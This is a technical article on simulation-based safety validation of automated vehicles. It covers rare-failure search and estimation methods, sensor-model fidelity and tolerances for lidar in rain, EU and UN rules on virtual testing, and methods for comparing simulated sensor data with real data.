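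Nearly all of these collisions followed one pattern, and they were not very probable. Their average log-likelihood was −2,870, against −1,491 for the failures that a generative sampler found in the same test. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in length, but a difference of nearly 1,400 in log-likelihood is enormous. The search settings also had a large effect. In a trial with a penalty of 500 for a run without a collision, the program caused collisions in 45% of runs. With a penalty of 10,000, it caused collisions in 96% of runs, but the errors it used were much less likely.

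Warner and colleagues set the size of the errors from an assumed accuracy requirement. They argue that a sensor meeting this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests, but that doesn't follow if real errors persist from one time step to the next. The collisions needed an error to the left over several time steps. The program scores each step separately, so it gives such a sequence a very low probability, but a slightly misaligned sensor would produce that error in every frame.

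### How many random runs a rate requires

Even the most likely failure may be rare enough to accept, so engineers also need to estimate how often the system fails. ISO 21448 requires developers to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. In its example, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers cause one such collision every B kilometres, the system must cover about 3B kilometres without needless braking to show this with 95% confidence. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce this distance. They found that all of them had gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

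The simplest way to estimate a failure rate in simulation is to draw scenes from their real-world distribution and count failures. If the failure probability is 1 in 100,000, about 300,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 30 seconds per run, they take 104 days on one computer. One failure is also too few for a precise estimate of the rate. With N runs and a failure probability P, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(NP), so an error of 10% requires 100/P runs. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, that is ten million runs, the number *SCARCE* (2026) quotes, and they would take more than nine years on the same computer.

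### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenes more often than they really occur, then corrects for this when it counts the failures. The pedestrian example can illustrate it with a lighter coat that reflects 42% of the light, because the lidar then fails to meet its requirement only above 20 mm/h of rain. The rain rate r again follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm/h, without the scenario's upper limit. Its density is p(r) = ½ e^(−r/2), and the exact failure probability is

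P = e^(−20/2) = e^(−10) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁵

Plain sampling needs 100/P, or about 2.2 million runs, for a relative error of 10%.

Engineers can instead draw the rain rate from an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 mm/h. This is the proposal distribution, with density q(r) = (1/20) e^(−r/20). Now e^(−1), or 37%, of the runs fail. To correct for the excess, the program multiplies each failure by a weight, which is the ratio of the two densities:

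w(r) = p(r) / q(r) = 10 e^(−0.45r)

A failure at 20 mm/h has a weight of 0.0012, and one at 25 mm/h has a weight of 0.00013. The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs. On average it equals P, because q(r) × w(r) = p(r).

The number of runs depends on how much the weighted results vary. The average of their squares is

∫ p(r)² / q(r) dr, from 20 to infinity, = (5/0.95) e^(−19) ≈ 2.95 × 10⁻⁸

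Dividing by P² gives 14.3, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 13.3 for one run. With N runs the relative error is √(13.3/N), which is 10% when N is about 1,330. At 30 seconds each, these runs take 11 hours instead of two years.

The ideal proposal is the distribution of failures. Every weight would then equal P, so one run would be enough, but constructing this proposal requires knowing P in advance. For the average to be correct, the proposal must be able to produce every failure that can really occur (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

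The estimated failure rate depends on p(r) being right, and engineers have to infer that distribution from weather records. Any error in the simulated sensors also affects the estimate.

### The cross-entropy method

The proposal with a mean of 20 mm/h was easy to choose because the failure threshold was known. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from the simulations. It starts with the real distribution, runs a batch of scenes and selects those with the lowest robustness values, even if none of them fails. It then fits a new proposal to the selected scenes, using the same kind of weights as before, and repeats the process from the new proposal. For an exponential distribution, the best-fitting mean is the weighted average of the selected rain rates.

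In the example, the robustness value falls as the rain gets heavier, so the worst tenth of a batch is the tenth with the heaviest rain. With large batches, the averages would change as follows.

| Batch | Mean rain rate of the proposal | Selected scenes | Mean of the next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 mm/h | Above 4.6 mm/h | 6.6 mm/h |
| 2 | 6.6 mm/h | Above 15.2 mm/h | 17.2 mm/h |
| 3 | 17.2 mm/h | Above 20 mm/h (all failures) | 22 mm/h |

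The final proposal is about as good as the one chosen by hand. The three batches of 1,000 runs and the 1,330 runs for the final estimate total 4,330, still about 500 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

A driving system makes many decisions in sequence, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) addressed this by letting the proposal depend on the current state. In their test, a car followed another at 70 km/h in CARLA and had to stop when the car ahead braked. A perception error model, fitted to a camera detector's results on KITTI, determined whether the car ahead was detected in each frame.

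The learned proposal barely changed the chance of detection while the cars were far enough apart, but lowered it at distances where a miss was dangerous. After ten batches of 100 runs, 52 of the final 100 ended in a crash, defined as a gap of less than 2 m. The estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ten thousand runs without the proposal had produced no crash. The low estimate depends on the model drawing each miss independently, and a lasting cause of misses, such as glare, would raise it by many orders of magnitude.

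### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities, without needing a proposal distribution of a particular shape. In the rain example, one tenth of rain rates exceed 4.6 mm/h, one tenth of those exceed 9.2, one tenth of those exceed 13.8, one tenth of those exceed 18.4, and 45% of those exceed 20. The probability of exceeding 20 mm/h is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.45 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, as before.

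In practice the program doesn't know these levels in advance. It runs 1,000 random scenes and keeps the 100 with the lowest robustness values. It then repeatedly makes small changes to each of these, accepting a change only if the scene stays beyond the level reached. The rules for proposing and accepting changes preserve the original probabilities. After 900 new runs it has 1,000 scenes beyond the first level, keeps the worst 100 again, and continues until enough of them fail. Five rounds take 4,600 runs here. The relative error would be about 19% if the runs were independent, but it is larger because each new scene resembles the one it came from.

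Engineers have used the method for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail, according to *SCARCE*. The method depends on a score that shows which scenes are closer to failure, so it can't make progress where the score is flat. Innes and Ramamoorthy consider this kind of sampling impractical when a full driving simulation has to run for every small change.

### Generative samplers of failures

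The cross-entropy method usually fits a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, but failures of a driving system may form several separate groups. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample through many small corrections. Here each sample is a sequence of disturbances, and the network takes a desired robustness value as an input. In each round, the training program lowers the desired value, runs the generated sequences in the simulator, adds them to its data with their actual robustness values, and retrains the network on the sequences with the lowest values.

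In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) checked such a sampler against random runs. A simulated car crossed a junction while another vehicle approached from one of four directions, and the sampler added errors to the other vehicle's measured position and speed. Collisions were rarest when the other vehicle came from the south, with 1,028 in 707.2 million random runs, or 1.45 per million. In this case, the diffusion model caused a collision in 21% of its runs. The cross-entropy method caused none, so an engineer relying on it would have reported a collision rate of zero.

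The diffusion model did worse for the other directions, where only 0.5% to 1.6% of its runs ended in a collision. For vehicles from the north, it produced collisions only about six times as often as random sampling, and the cross-entropy method did better. The diffusion model found a wider variety of failures than the cross-entropy method in every case. But for vehicles from the west, its samples covered only 43% of the range of failures that random sampling found, compared with 24% for the cross-entropy method.

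In the truck test by Warner and colleagues, a diffusion sampler produced nine collisions in 300 runs. These were more varied and far more likely than the collisions found by stress testing, but finding each one took about 20 times as much computing. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine.

A generative sampler shows what failures look like but doesn't directly estimate their rate. To compute importance sampling weights, one also needs the probability that the network generates each sequence. Diffusion models can in principle provide this probability, but that takes additional computation.

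### When a sampler misses a failure region

If a proposal never produces one kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and its calculated error can still be small. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues use a simple test problem that makes this easy to see. A program draws two independent numbers from a standard bell curve, and a failure occurs when the second number is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3. Each of these two regions has a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the total is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. (The paper's table gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about ten times too high.)

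If the proposal is centred on the region where both numbers are positive, a few thousand runs will give an estimate close to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. This is half the true value, but the program will report a small error because it calculates the error from the weights of those runs, and none of them fall in the other region. If the missed region were more common than the sampled one, the estimate could be too low by any factor.

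Innes and Ramamoorthy's braking test contains a more extreme case, a proposal used for comparison that missed the car ahead in half of all frames, whatever the distance. It caused 77 crashes in 100 runs, more than the learned proposal, but estimated the crash probability at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ instead of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The stated error of its estimate was only 18%. Almost all of these crashes included many misses that weren't needed to cause them, which made them extremely improbable. Crashes in which the detector failed only at the critical moment account for most of the true probability, and the proposal almost never produced them. In theory it could have, so its average over an unlimited number of runs would have been right.

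If the estimate grows as engineers add runs, the sampler may have been missing a region where crashes occur. The crash estimate from this proposal was 18,000 times as large with 1,000 runs as with 100. But this check fails if the sampler never reaches the missing region.

Engineers can also draw a tenth of the scenes from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so a single run can't dominate the estimate. In the rain example, that would be 133 of the 1,330 runs. Those 133 runs would have a 95% chance of revealing another failure region only if its probability were above about 2%. To find rarer regions, engineers have to start several searches from different places and include every group of failures they find in the proposal. The resulting estimate covers only known failures, and any undiscovered ones would make the true failure rate higher.

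## How accurate the sensor and environment models must be

A failure-rate estimate also depends on how accurate the simulated sensors are. If the lidar model makes rain too transparent, the software detects pedestrians too early, and extra runs won't correct the error. *Unsettled Issues in Determining Appropriate Modeling Fidelity for Automated Driving Systems Simulation* (Beiker, 2019) listed how to measure fidelity among the industry's open problems. Regulators have since written rules for virtual testing, but they largely let manufacturers decide how much error is acceptable.

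### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. A manufacturer that submits simulation results as evidence must show that the simulation is credible. Among other things, it must:

- choose measures for comparing the simulation with reality, such as the detection rate, set a threshold for how closely they must agree, and justify the threshold for the purpose of the test;
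- use sensitivity analysis to identify the parameters that influence the results most, and calibrate those parameters carefully;
- estimate how uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model affects the results, and add a safety margin to match;
- document all this in a simulation handbook for the approval authority, which may also run physical tests.

The 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, contains no numerical tolerance for sensor models, although it gives numbers for other requirements. For example, a vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

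Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) write in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the Commission's voluntary guidance, that virtual tests can be built in so many ways that it is "practically impossible" to set meaningful thresholds for all of them. They offer rating scales instead, many of them from NASA. On the scale for sensitivity analysis, a manufacturer reaches the top level by studying most of the parameters and identifying most of the key sensitivities. This scale rates how thorough the engineers were, so a manufacturer could reach the top level with a lidar model whose outputs are off by 30%. The validation scale does require the model's outputs to agree with real data, but the manufacturer decides how close the match must be.

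On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They fall under separate international agreements, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties to the relevant agreement on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

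The UN texts are unlikely to fix a tolerance for sensor models. Both drafts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes the draft of No. 26 in similar terms. UNECE is also preparing guidance on simulation credibility, but its *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) adds no new obligations.

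*Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026), from the British industry association TechWorks, defines how to produce a handbook for a sensor model and what it should contain. The handbook has to show that the model is credible within the simulator that uses it. This matters because a lidar model that works well with measured reflectances will give wrong results in a simulator that gives coats a colour but no reflectance.

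### Listing the effects that could change the verdict

A sensor effect needs a tolerance only if an error in it could change whether a test passes. Engineers can look for such effects by tracing a failure back through its causes. PerCollECT (Perception Sensor Collaborative Effect and Cause Tree) is an open-source framework for this. In ASAM's product directory entry *Specification of Perception Sensor Simulation*, the company Persival describes combining PerCollECT with the triggering conditions of ISO 21448 and with CEPRA, a relevance analysis of causes, effects and phenomena.

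For the pedestrian in rain, a simple tree might look like this:

- The object list does not contain the pedestrian.
  - The lidar records too few points on the pedestrian.
    - The echo is too weak because of rain in the air, a wet coat, spray, or water on the sensor's cover.
    - Sunlight has raised the detection threshold.
    - A raindrop near the sensor returns a stronger echo.
  - The lidar records enough points, but the network does not recognise them.
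    - Distance errors blur the pedestrian's shape.
    - False points from the rain surround the pedestrian.
    - An umbrella changes the pedestrian's outline.

Engineers can drop some of these branches from the tree. Distance errors of a few centimetres hardly blur a pedestrian half a metre wide. A pulse passes on average only 0.06 raindrops close enough to reflect more light back than the coat, so the lidar would lose at most about 6% of its points to them. Water on the cover has to stay because earlier studies found that it has a large effect, and so does any branch whose effect nobody has measured.

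### Ranking the effects by sensitivity

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when a model's parameters change. *A Methodology for Validation of a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (Ngo, 2023) applies it to a radar model because simulating every radar effect in detail takes too much computing time. Ngo varied the parameters within set bounds and passed the simulated detections to a program that groups reflections from the same object. The parameters that changed the grouping most should be modelled in the most detail.

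Ngo measured the effect on the grouping program because changes in the raw radar data can be misleading. A large change in echo strength may leave the groups unchanged, while a small shift in position may split one car into two. The ranking therefore applies only to the program that Ngo tested. Ngo analyzed the lowest, mean and highest grouping scores separately. The lowest scores matter most in a search for corner cases, since an effect that hardly changes the average can still determine how bad the worst cases are.

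The pedestrian example shows how such a ranking works. In 12 mm/h of rain, the lidar first detects the 30% coat at 76.9 m, just short of the required 77.1 m. The table shows how much this distance changes when each model value is set to either end of its uncertainty range. The 25% uncertainty for attenuation is the accuracy of the formula that Kilic and colleagues quote, and the other two uncertainties are assumptions.

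| Model value | Uncertainty | Change in distance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectance the coat loses per mm/h of rain | 2% ± 1% | ±5.4 m | 79% |
| Attenuation by rain in the air | ±25% | ±2.2 m | 13% |
| Reflectance of the dry coat | ±5% | ±1.7 m | 8% |

If the three errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.1 m. A perfect model of attenuation would reduce it only to 5.7 m. Measuring the coat's loss of reflectance to within a tenth of its value would reduce it to 3.0 m. Spraying a coat with water and measuring its reflectance would therefore be a better use of an engineer's time than refining the model of the raindrops.

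Dry reflectance would rank above the loss from wetting if the ranking ignored how well engineers know each value. A 10% error in dry reflectance moves the distance by 3.4 m, three times as much as a 10% error in the loss from wetting. But a laboratory can measure a dry coat's reflectance accurately, while the figure for wetting is a guess.

The scene also affects the ranking. Wetting has no effect on a dry day, so an analysis of dry scenes alone would rank it last. Changing one value at a time can mislead in the same way, because the wet coat and the rain in the air cause the failure at 16 mm/h only in combination. Engineers therefore have to vary the values together, over all the conditions the search will cover.

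### Turning a margin into a tolerance

The robustness value shows how much error a verdict can withstand. In the range equation, ln R + αR = ln R₀, a small error Δα in the extinction coefficient changes the detection range R by

ΔR = −R × αR / (1 + αR) × Δα/α

With a dry coat and an R₀ of 100 m, the lidar just reaches 77.1 m when α is 0.0034 per metre. Here αR is 0.26, so a 10% error in α changes the range by 77.1 × 0.26/1.26 × 0.1, or about 1.6 m. If engineers know α only to within 10%, a simulated margin of +1 m or −1 m near this point is too small to show whether the car passes, and they should record the case as undecided.

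Near this point, a 10% error in reflectance moves the range by 3.1 m. If both errors can occur and act in the same direction, they total 4.7 m. An engineer could then count a scene as a pass only if the first detection in the simulation is at 81.8 m or more. This adds a safety margin of the kind the European Commission requires. Adding the errors is more cautious than taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and it suits this case because a wrong rain rate would affect both the air and the coat.

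Engineers can also state the tolerance as an error in echo strength, which they can measure on the real lidar. Near 77.1 m, one metre of margin corresponds to an error of about 3.3% in echo strength. For a scene with a margin of 3 m, the model must therefore predict the echo strength to within about 10%, whatever causes the error.

Engineers can also work backwards and calculate, for each scene, how wrong a model value would have to be to reverse the verdict. The next table shows these errors for the 30% coat as it gets wet, changing one value at a time.

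| Rain rate | Robustness value | Attenuation that would reverse the verdict | Wet-coat reflectance that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm/h | +12.1 m | 3.5 times the modelled value | 27% lower |
| 12 mm/h | −0.2 m | 3% lower | 1% higher |
| 16 mm/h | −5.6 m | 56% lower | 18% higher |
| 20 mm/h | −10.5 m | 97% lower | 41% higher |

An attenuation formula accurate to 25% is good enough to determine whether the car stops in time in 4, 16 and 20 mm/h of rain. The result is uncertain only between about 10.4 and 13.5 mm/h. The coat's reflectance is a bigger source of uncertainty. In 16 mm/h of rain, the car fails to stop in time if the coat loses 2% of its reflectance per mm/h, but stops in time if it loses 1.2%, so the failure remains unproven until somebody measures a wet coat. In 20 mm/h, the car fails even if the loss is only 1% per mm/h, unless the true attenuation is also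 at least 15% lower than the formula predicts.

These formulas assume that perception succeeds as soon as the echo crosses the lidar's threshold. No such formula exists for a neural network, so engineers must rerun the scene with the model values at both ends of their uncertainty ranges. With three uncertain values, testing every combination of extremes takes eight runs. If perception passes all eight or fails all eight, the models are probably accurate enough for that scene. Repeating this for every scene in a search would take too long, but engineers can do it for the failures they intend to act on and for a sample of the passes.

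Environment models can need tighter tolerances than sensor models. In the earlier camera example, the shaded back of a stopped car gives 100 electrons per pixel, the road behind it gives 120, and glare adds 2,000 to both. A 10% error in the glare changes the noise by about 5%. But if the modeled paint is 10% too bright, the car gives 110 electrons, which halves its contrast with the road. Many corner cases depend on a small difference between two brightnesses, and a small error in either one can change that difference greatly.

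### Tighter tolerances for failure rates

Estimating a failure rate requires more accurate models than judging a single scene does. In the example with the 42% coat, the lidar fails above 20 mm/h of rain, and the failure probability is e^(−20/2), or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the true threshold is 18 mm/h, the probability is e^(−18/2), which is 2.7 times as high.

If the true attenuation is 25% higher than the formula predicts, the lidar fails at 18 mm/h and above. If it is 25% lower, the lidar fails only from about 22 mm/h. An error of up to 25% in either direction therefore puts the failure probability anywhere between 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 12 × 10⁻⁵, a sevenfold range. The 1,330 importance-sampling runs gave a relative error of 10%, but that figure covers only sampling randomness. More runs would reduce it but would not narrow the sevenfold range.

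To keep the model's contribution to 10% as well, engineers would need to know the threshold to within 0.2 mm/h and the attenuation to within about 2.5%. Because drop sizes vary, no formula based on rain rate alone is likely to be that accurate. Engineers can instead treat drop size as another random parameter, or report the whole range of the estimate.

The required accuracy depends on how quickly the probability falls near the threshold. If rain rates were instead spread evenly between 0 and 40 mm/h, moving the threshold from 20 to 18 mm/h would raise the failure probability from 50% to only 55%.

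### Why search needs more accurate models

A scene can get a low score because the car fails or because the simulator is wrong, and a search program treats both cases the same way. Suppose a lidar model is exact in 999 scenes out of 1,000 but detects the pedestrian 20 m too late in the remaining one, so its average error is 2 cm. If the car really fails in 1% of scenes, usually by about 5 m, random testing finds about ten real failures for every false alarm. But in the faulty scenes, a scene with a true margin of +5 m gets a score of −15 m. A search for the lowest score will therefore move towards the faulty scenes and rank them above the real failures.

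The same thing happens when every scene has a moderate error. Suppose that true scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation τ, and that the model's errors are independent of them, average zero and have a standard deviation σ. If both follow bell curves and a scene scores D metres below the average, the part of D that comes from model error is on average

D × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

With τ = 10 m and σ = 3 m, the lowest of 1,000 random scenes scores about 34 m below the average, and 2.8 m of that is model error. Once a search has narrowed its range to similar scenes, τ may be only 3 m. The lowest of 1,000 scores is then about 14 m below the average, and half of that is model error. Rerunning the scene with new random numbers corrects for noise but not for model error, which is the same every time.

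For example, a simple lidar model might cast one ray every 0.2°. At 77.1 m, the rays are 27 cm apart, so a vertical pole 5 cm wide can stand between two of them and return no points. A real pulse is 23 cm wide at that distance, which leaves gaps of only 4 cm, so at least one pulse always touches the pole. A search that can move the pole sideways will soon find a position where the simple model misses it.

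The average error on ordinary scenes is therefore a poor guide to the error on the scenes that a search returns. Engineers need a limit on the error that holds throughout the search space. If the model is never wrong by more than 3 m, every simulated failure by more than 3 m would also occur in reality. Such a limit is hard to establish because tests against reality cover only some conditions. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend comparing the conditions in which engineers validated the model with those in which they use it, and stating how far they extrapolate. If engineers validated the lidar model in rain of up to 10 mm/h, a search that allows up to 20 mm/h is likely to return scenes from the unvalidated upper half of that range.

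The European regulation could help expose such errors, because it requires the manufacturer to explore the input parameters widely enough to identify combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. Engineers could use the same search program for this, with a score that measures physical consistency instead of the car's safety. For example, they could look for scenes where moving an object further away makes its echo stronger. The regulation also suggests comparing different modelling approaches. A search for the largest disagreement between two independently written lidar models would find scenes where at least one is wrong, but would miss errors that both share.

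These checks matter most for errors that make the simulator too optimistic. If the lidar model leaves out water on the cover, perception scores well in scenes with heavy spray, and the search moves on to other scenes. Engineers will miss this error if they check only the failures that the search reports, because those checks reveal only false alarms.

### When a simple model is enough

Not every test needs the most detailed model available. Ciuffo and colleagues say the usual practice is to run a vast number of scenarios in simpler simulators and a selected subset in more detailed ones. They also point out that a model can't be more accurate than the measurements behind it. A detailed model of wet cloth with guessed values could be less accurate than a single measured reflectance.

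A simple sensor model is enough when the test result doesn't depend on the details of the sensor. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the car has no room to stop, an ideal sensor model that accounts for line of sight shows the collision as well as a physical model would. A simple model is also enough to test the planner, for example to see whether it brakes when a vehicle disappears from the object list for half a second. Engineers can delete the vehicle from the list themselves, as Nascimento and colleagues did, and need a sensor model only to find out how often such disappearances happen.

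Comparing two versions of the software also requires less accurate models, because the same model errors affect both versions. Suppose that a new version detects weaker echoes, so that its R₀ for the dry coat is 110 m instead of 100 m. At an α of 0.0034, its range is 6.0 m longer than the old version's. If the true α is 25% higher, both ranges shrink by about 4 m, but the difference between them is still 5.5 m. The comparison fails if the model leaves out the effect that separates the versions. For example, a simulator without lens flare can't show that a new camera network is more accurate in flare.

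Engineers can also use a simple model that is wrong in a known direction. A lidar model that ignores wetting makes the coat too bright. If the car fails with this model, it would also fail with a wet coat, but a pass is inconclusive. With a deliberately pessimistic model, only a pass is conclusive. In 4 mm/h of rain, with twice the modelled attenuation and a coat that loses 3% of its reflectance per mm/h, the lidar still detects the pedestrian 5 m earlier than required. Engineers can therefore clear this scene without knowing either value precisely.

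This reasoning requires that a weaker signal never helps perception. That holds when a detector compares an echo with a fixed threshold, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian in a strong signal and find the same pedestrian in a weaker one. A bound from a simple model is therefore unreliable for failures inside the network and for glare, spray and multipath. For these, engineers need a model that reproduces the effect.

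## Measuring the accuracy of a sensor model

A tolerance such as "echo strength to within 10%" is useful only if engineers can measure the lidar model's error. They do this by comparing simulated sensor data with real data, which for years mostly meant that experts looked at plots of both. *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models* (Rosenberger, Wendler and colleagues, 2019) includes a typical example, with real and simulated lidar points on two parked cars. The real and simulated points look alike on only one of the cars, and the plots don't show whether either match is good enough for testing an automated car.

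### Rebuilding a real situation in the simulator

To measure the difference, engineers need the same situation in reality and in simulation. They get it by resimulation, which takes five steps:

1. They choose the sensor effects to test, the quantities to compare and the largest difference they will accept.
2. They record a real situation with the sensor. At the same time, reference instruments measure what the simulator will need, such as the rain rate and the positions of the car and the pedestrian.
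3. They check the recordings for errors.
4. They rebuild the scene from the reference measurements and run the sensor model, then repeat the run with the inputs shifted by their measurement uncertainty.
5. They compare the real output with the simulated output and report the difference together with its uncertainty.

The third step is easy to neglect. *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* (2025), a paper from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the company Persival, found no established method for it and proposes a series of checks. Engineers first test the reference instruments, as the Darmstadt team did by comparing its laser rangefinder with a second unit of the same type and with another manufacturer's device. Engineers then check that the files are complete, that the objects are where they should be, that the effect they want to study is present,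 and that no other effect interferes with it.

The uncertainty in the fifth step can be almost as large as the difference. Suppose engineers drive towards the pedestrian in the 30% coat ten times in 12 mm/h of rain. The real lidar first detects the pedestrian at 79.4 m on average, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the simulation gives 76.9 m. With ten runs, the average is uncertain by about 1.3 m. If the rain gauge may be wrong by 10%, the simulated distance is uncertain by 1.6 m. The model therefore detects the pedestrian 2.5 m too late, with a combined uncertainty of about 2 m. More runs would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rain gauge.

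Engineers also have to use separate recordings to calibrate and test a model. Rosenberger and colleagues divide the parameter space into cells and treat scenes in the same cell as identical, so a test scene must come from a cell that wasn't used for calibration. They accept that nobody can prove a sensor model valid in general, and that engineers can at most establish "sample validity", meaning that a systematic attempt to refute the model with real samples has failed.

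### Errors in the reference data

Rosenberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which a car with lidar drove through a car park at less than 10 km/h and stopped for a pedestrian pushing a shopping trolley. They resimulated the drive and compared the real and simulated lidar points on a grid. Their score is the share of cells occupied in the real data that are also occupied in the simulation, so a perfect match scores 1.

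The positions of the car and the parked vehicles were accurate to about 10 cm, roughly the size of the cells. Under these conditions, even a perfect lidar model can fail. If the reference instruments place a flat wall 5 cm too far away, the simulated points land in the wrong row of 10 cm cells half the time, and the average score is 0.5. Cells of 1 m would raise it to 0.95, but a cell that large can hold a whole pedestrian. Rosenberger and colleagues recommend cells at least ten times as large as the reference error, though their own were smaller.

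The score got worse as the objects got farther away. The simple lidar models may explain part of this, but errors in orientation have the same effect. An error of 0.1° in the car's heading moves a point 77.1 m away by 13 cm, which is more than one cell. All the models in the test failed a strict requirement for high overlap at long range, but the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from the models.

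Camera tests have a similar limit. VIVID, a German-Japanese research project, built and tested models of all three sensor types. In the project's white paper, *VIVID*, Aust, Amano and colleagues (2023) report that simulated and real pixel brightness agreed to within about 20%. They consider closer agreement unrealistic because background light alone makes the measured brightness vary by 20%.

That may not be accurate enough for glare. In the earlier example of a stopped car in low sun, the road is only 20% brighter than the car's shaded back, so a model that makes the car 20% too bright removes the contrast. An error that affects car and road equally does much less harm, so engineers should compare the ratio of the two brightnesses as well as each brightness separately. The ratio is also easier to measure, because varying background light affects it less.

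### Five levels of comparison

Engineers can compare real and simulated data at any stage from the raw signal to the final test result. They can also compare which parts of the input determined the network's output.

| Level | What engineers compare | What agreement can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Lidar voltage, radar spectrum, pixel brightness | Errors in later processing, such as a wrong detection threshold |
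| Detection list | Number, position and strength of the points | Differences in the few points that matter to the network |
| Object list | Reported objects, with position, size and class | Errors that have no effect in an easy scene but would in a hard one |
| Verdict | Pass or fail, and the robustness value | Errors that cancel each other out |
| Decisive evidence | The parts of the input that determined the output | Errors in the method that looks for the evidence |

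A sensor model can give the same verdict as the real sensor because two of its errors cancel out. Suppose that the real lidar first detects the coat with 30% reflectance at 76.9 m in 12 mm/h of rain, and that the lidar model ignores the wetting of the coat. An engineer who adjusts the attenuation until the simulation also gives 76.9 m will end up with about twice the true value. The verdict now matches the recording. But if the coat were waterproof and reflected as much light wet as dry, the real lidar would detect it at 86.8 m, while the simulation would still give 76.9 m and report a failure. Comparing raw echoes at several distances would have exposed the mistake, because wetting weakens the echo by the same fraction at every distance, while the effect of attenuation grows with distance. At 20 m, the simulated echo from the original coat is 23% too strong.

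Manufacturers often don't give access to a sensor's raw data, so the Darmstadt team could test its lidar model only on the detection list. Simulated and measured raw data can differ even when the detections match. In one VIVID experiment, an antenna array sent artificial echoes of a car to a real radar. The radar detected the car at the intended 30 m, but the noise and the signal strength differed from the simulation. Aust and colleagues attribute the extra noise to reflections from the array and to noise that the equipment adds on purpose to keep the radar from wrongly detecting a blockage.

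VIVID's lidar test used the detection list. The team recorded a vehicle in daylight on a Japanese proving ground and resimulated the drive frame by frame. The number of points on the vehicle was off by 8.83% on average and their mean intensity by 8.90%. If intensity is proportional to echo strength, an error of 8.9% would shift the pedestrian's first detection, near 77.1 m, by about 2.7 m. The model is therefore accurate enough to judge a scene with a margin of 5 m, if it is as accurate for a pedestrian in a wet coat as for a dry car.

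The team also trained the lidar detector PointPillars on simulated data and ran it on both real and simulated data, but the white paper gives no scores for this comparison. For cameras, it describes a more useful check, in which the software failed to recognise a traffic light with the sun behind it in both the real and the simulated image. A search for corner cases depends on the simulator reproducing such failures, and a test can't show whether it does if the real system succeeds. Comparing object lists is similarly uninformative for a pedestrian 20 m away in dry weather, because almost any lidar model will make that pedestrian detectable.

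### Counting points at each distance

Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations*, propose a check that needs only lidar points and the boxes around objects. A pedestrian or a car moves away from a parked vehicle in a straight line at walking pace, and a program counts the points on it in every frame. The program sorts the frames into distance steps of 1 m and averages the real count r and the simulated count s in each step. The score is

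1 − average of |s − r| / r

with negative results set to 0. A score of 1 means identical counts.

The team compared a real 128-channel lidar with three versions of it in the CARLA simulator. The real lidar concentrates 104 of its channels in a band about 10° high around the horizon. The simple version had the channel count and field of view from the data sheet but spread the channels evenly. Another version reproduced only the dense band, again with even spacing. For the custom version, the team changed CARLA's source code to give every channel its true angle.

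| Lidar version | Score for the pedestrian | Score for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.213 | 0.267 |
| Dense band only | 0.558 | 0.656 |
| Custom | 0.559 | 0.709 |

The simple version's counts for the pedestrian were off by 79% on average, so copying values from a data sheet can produce a very inaccurate simulated lidar. The custom version's counts were still off by 44%. Differences between the real and the simulated pedestrian probably explain some of that error, and each figure is based on a single run.

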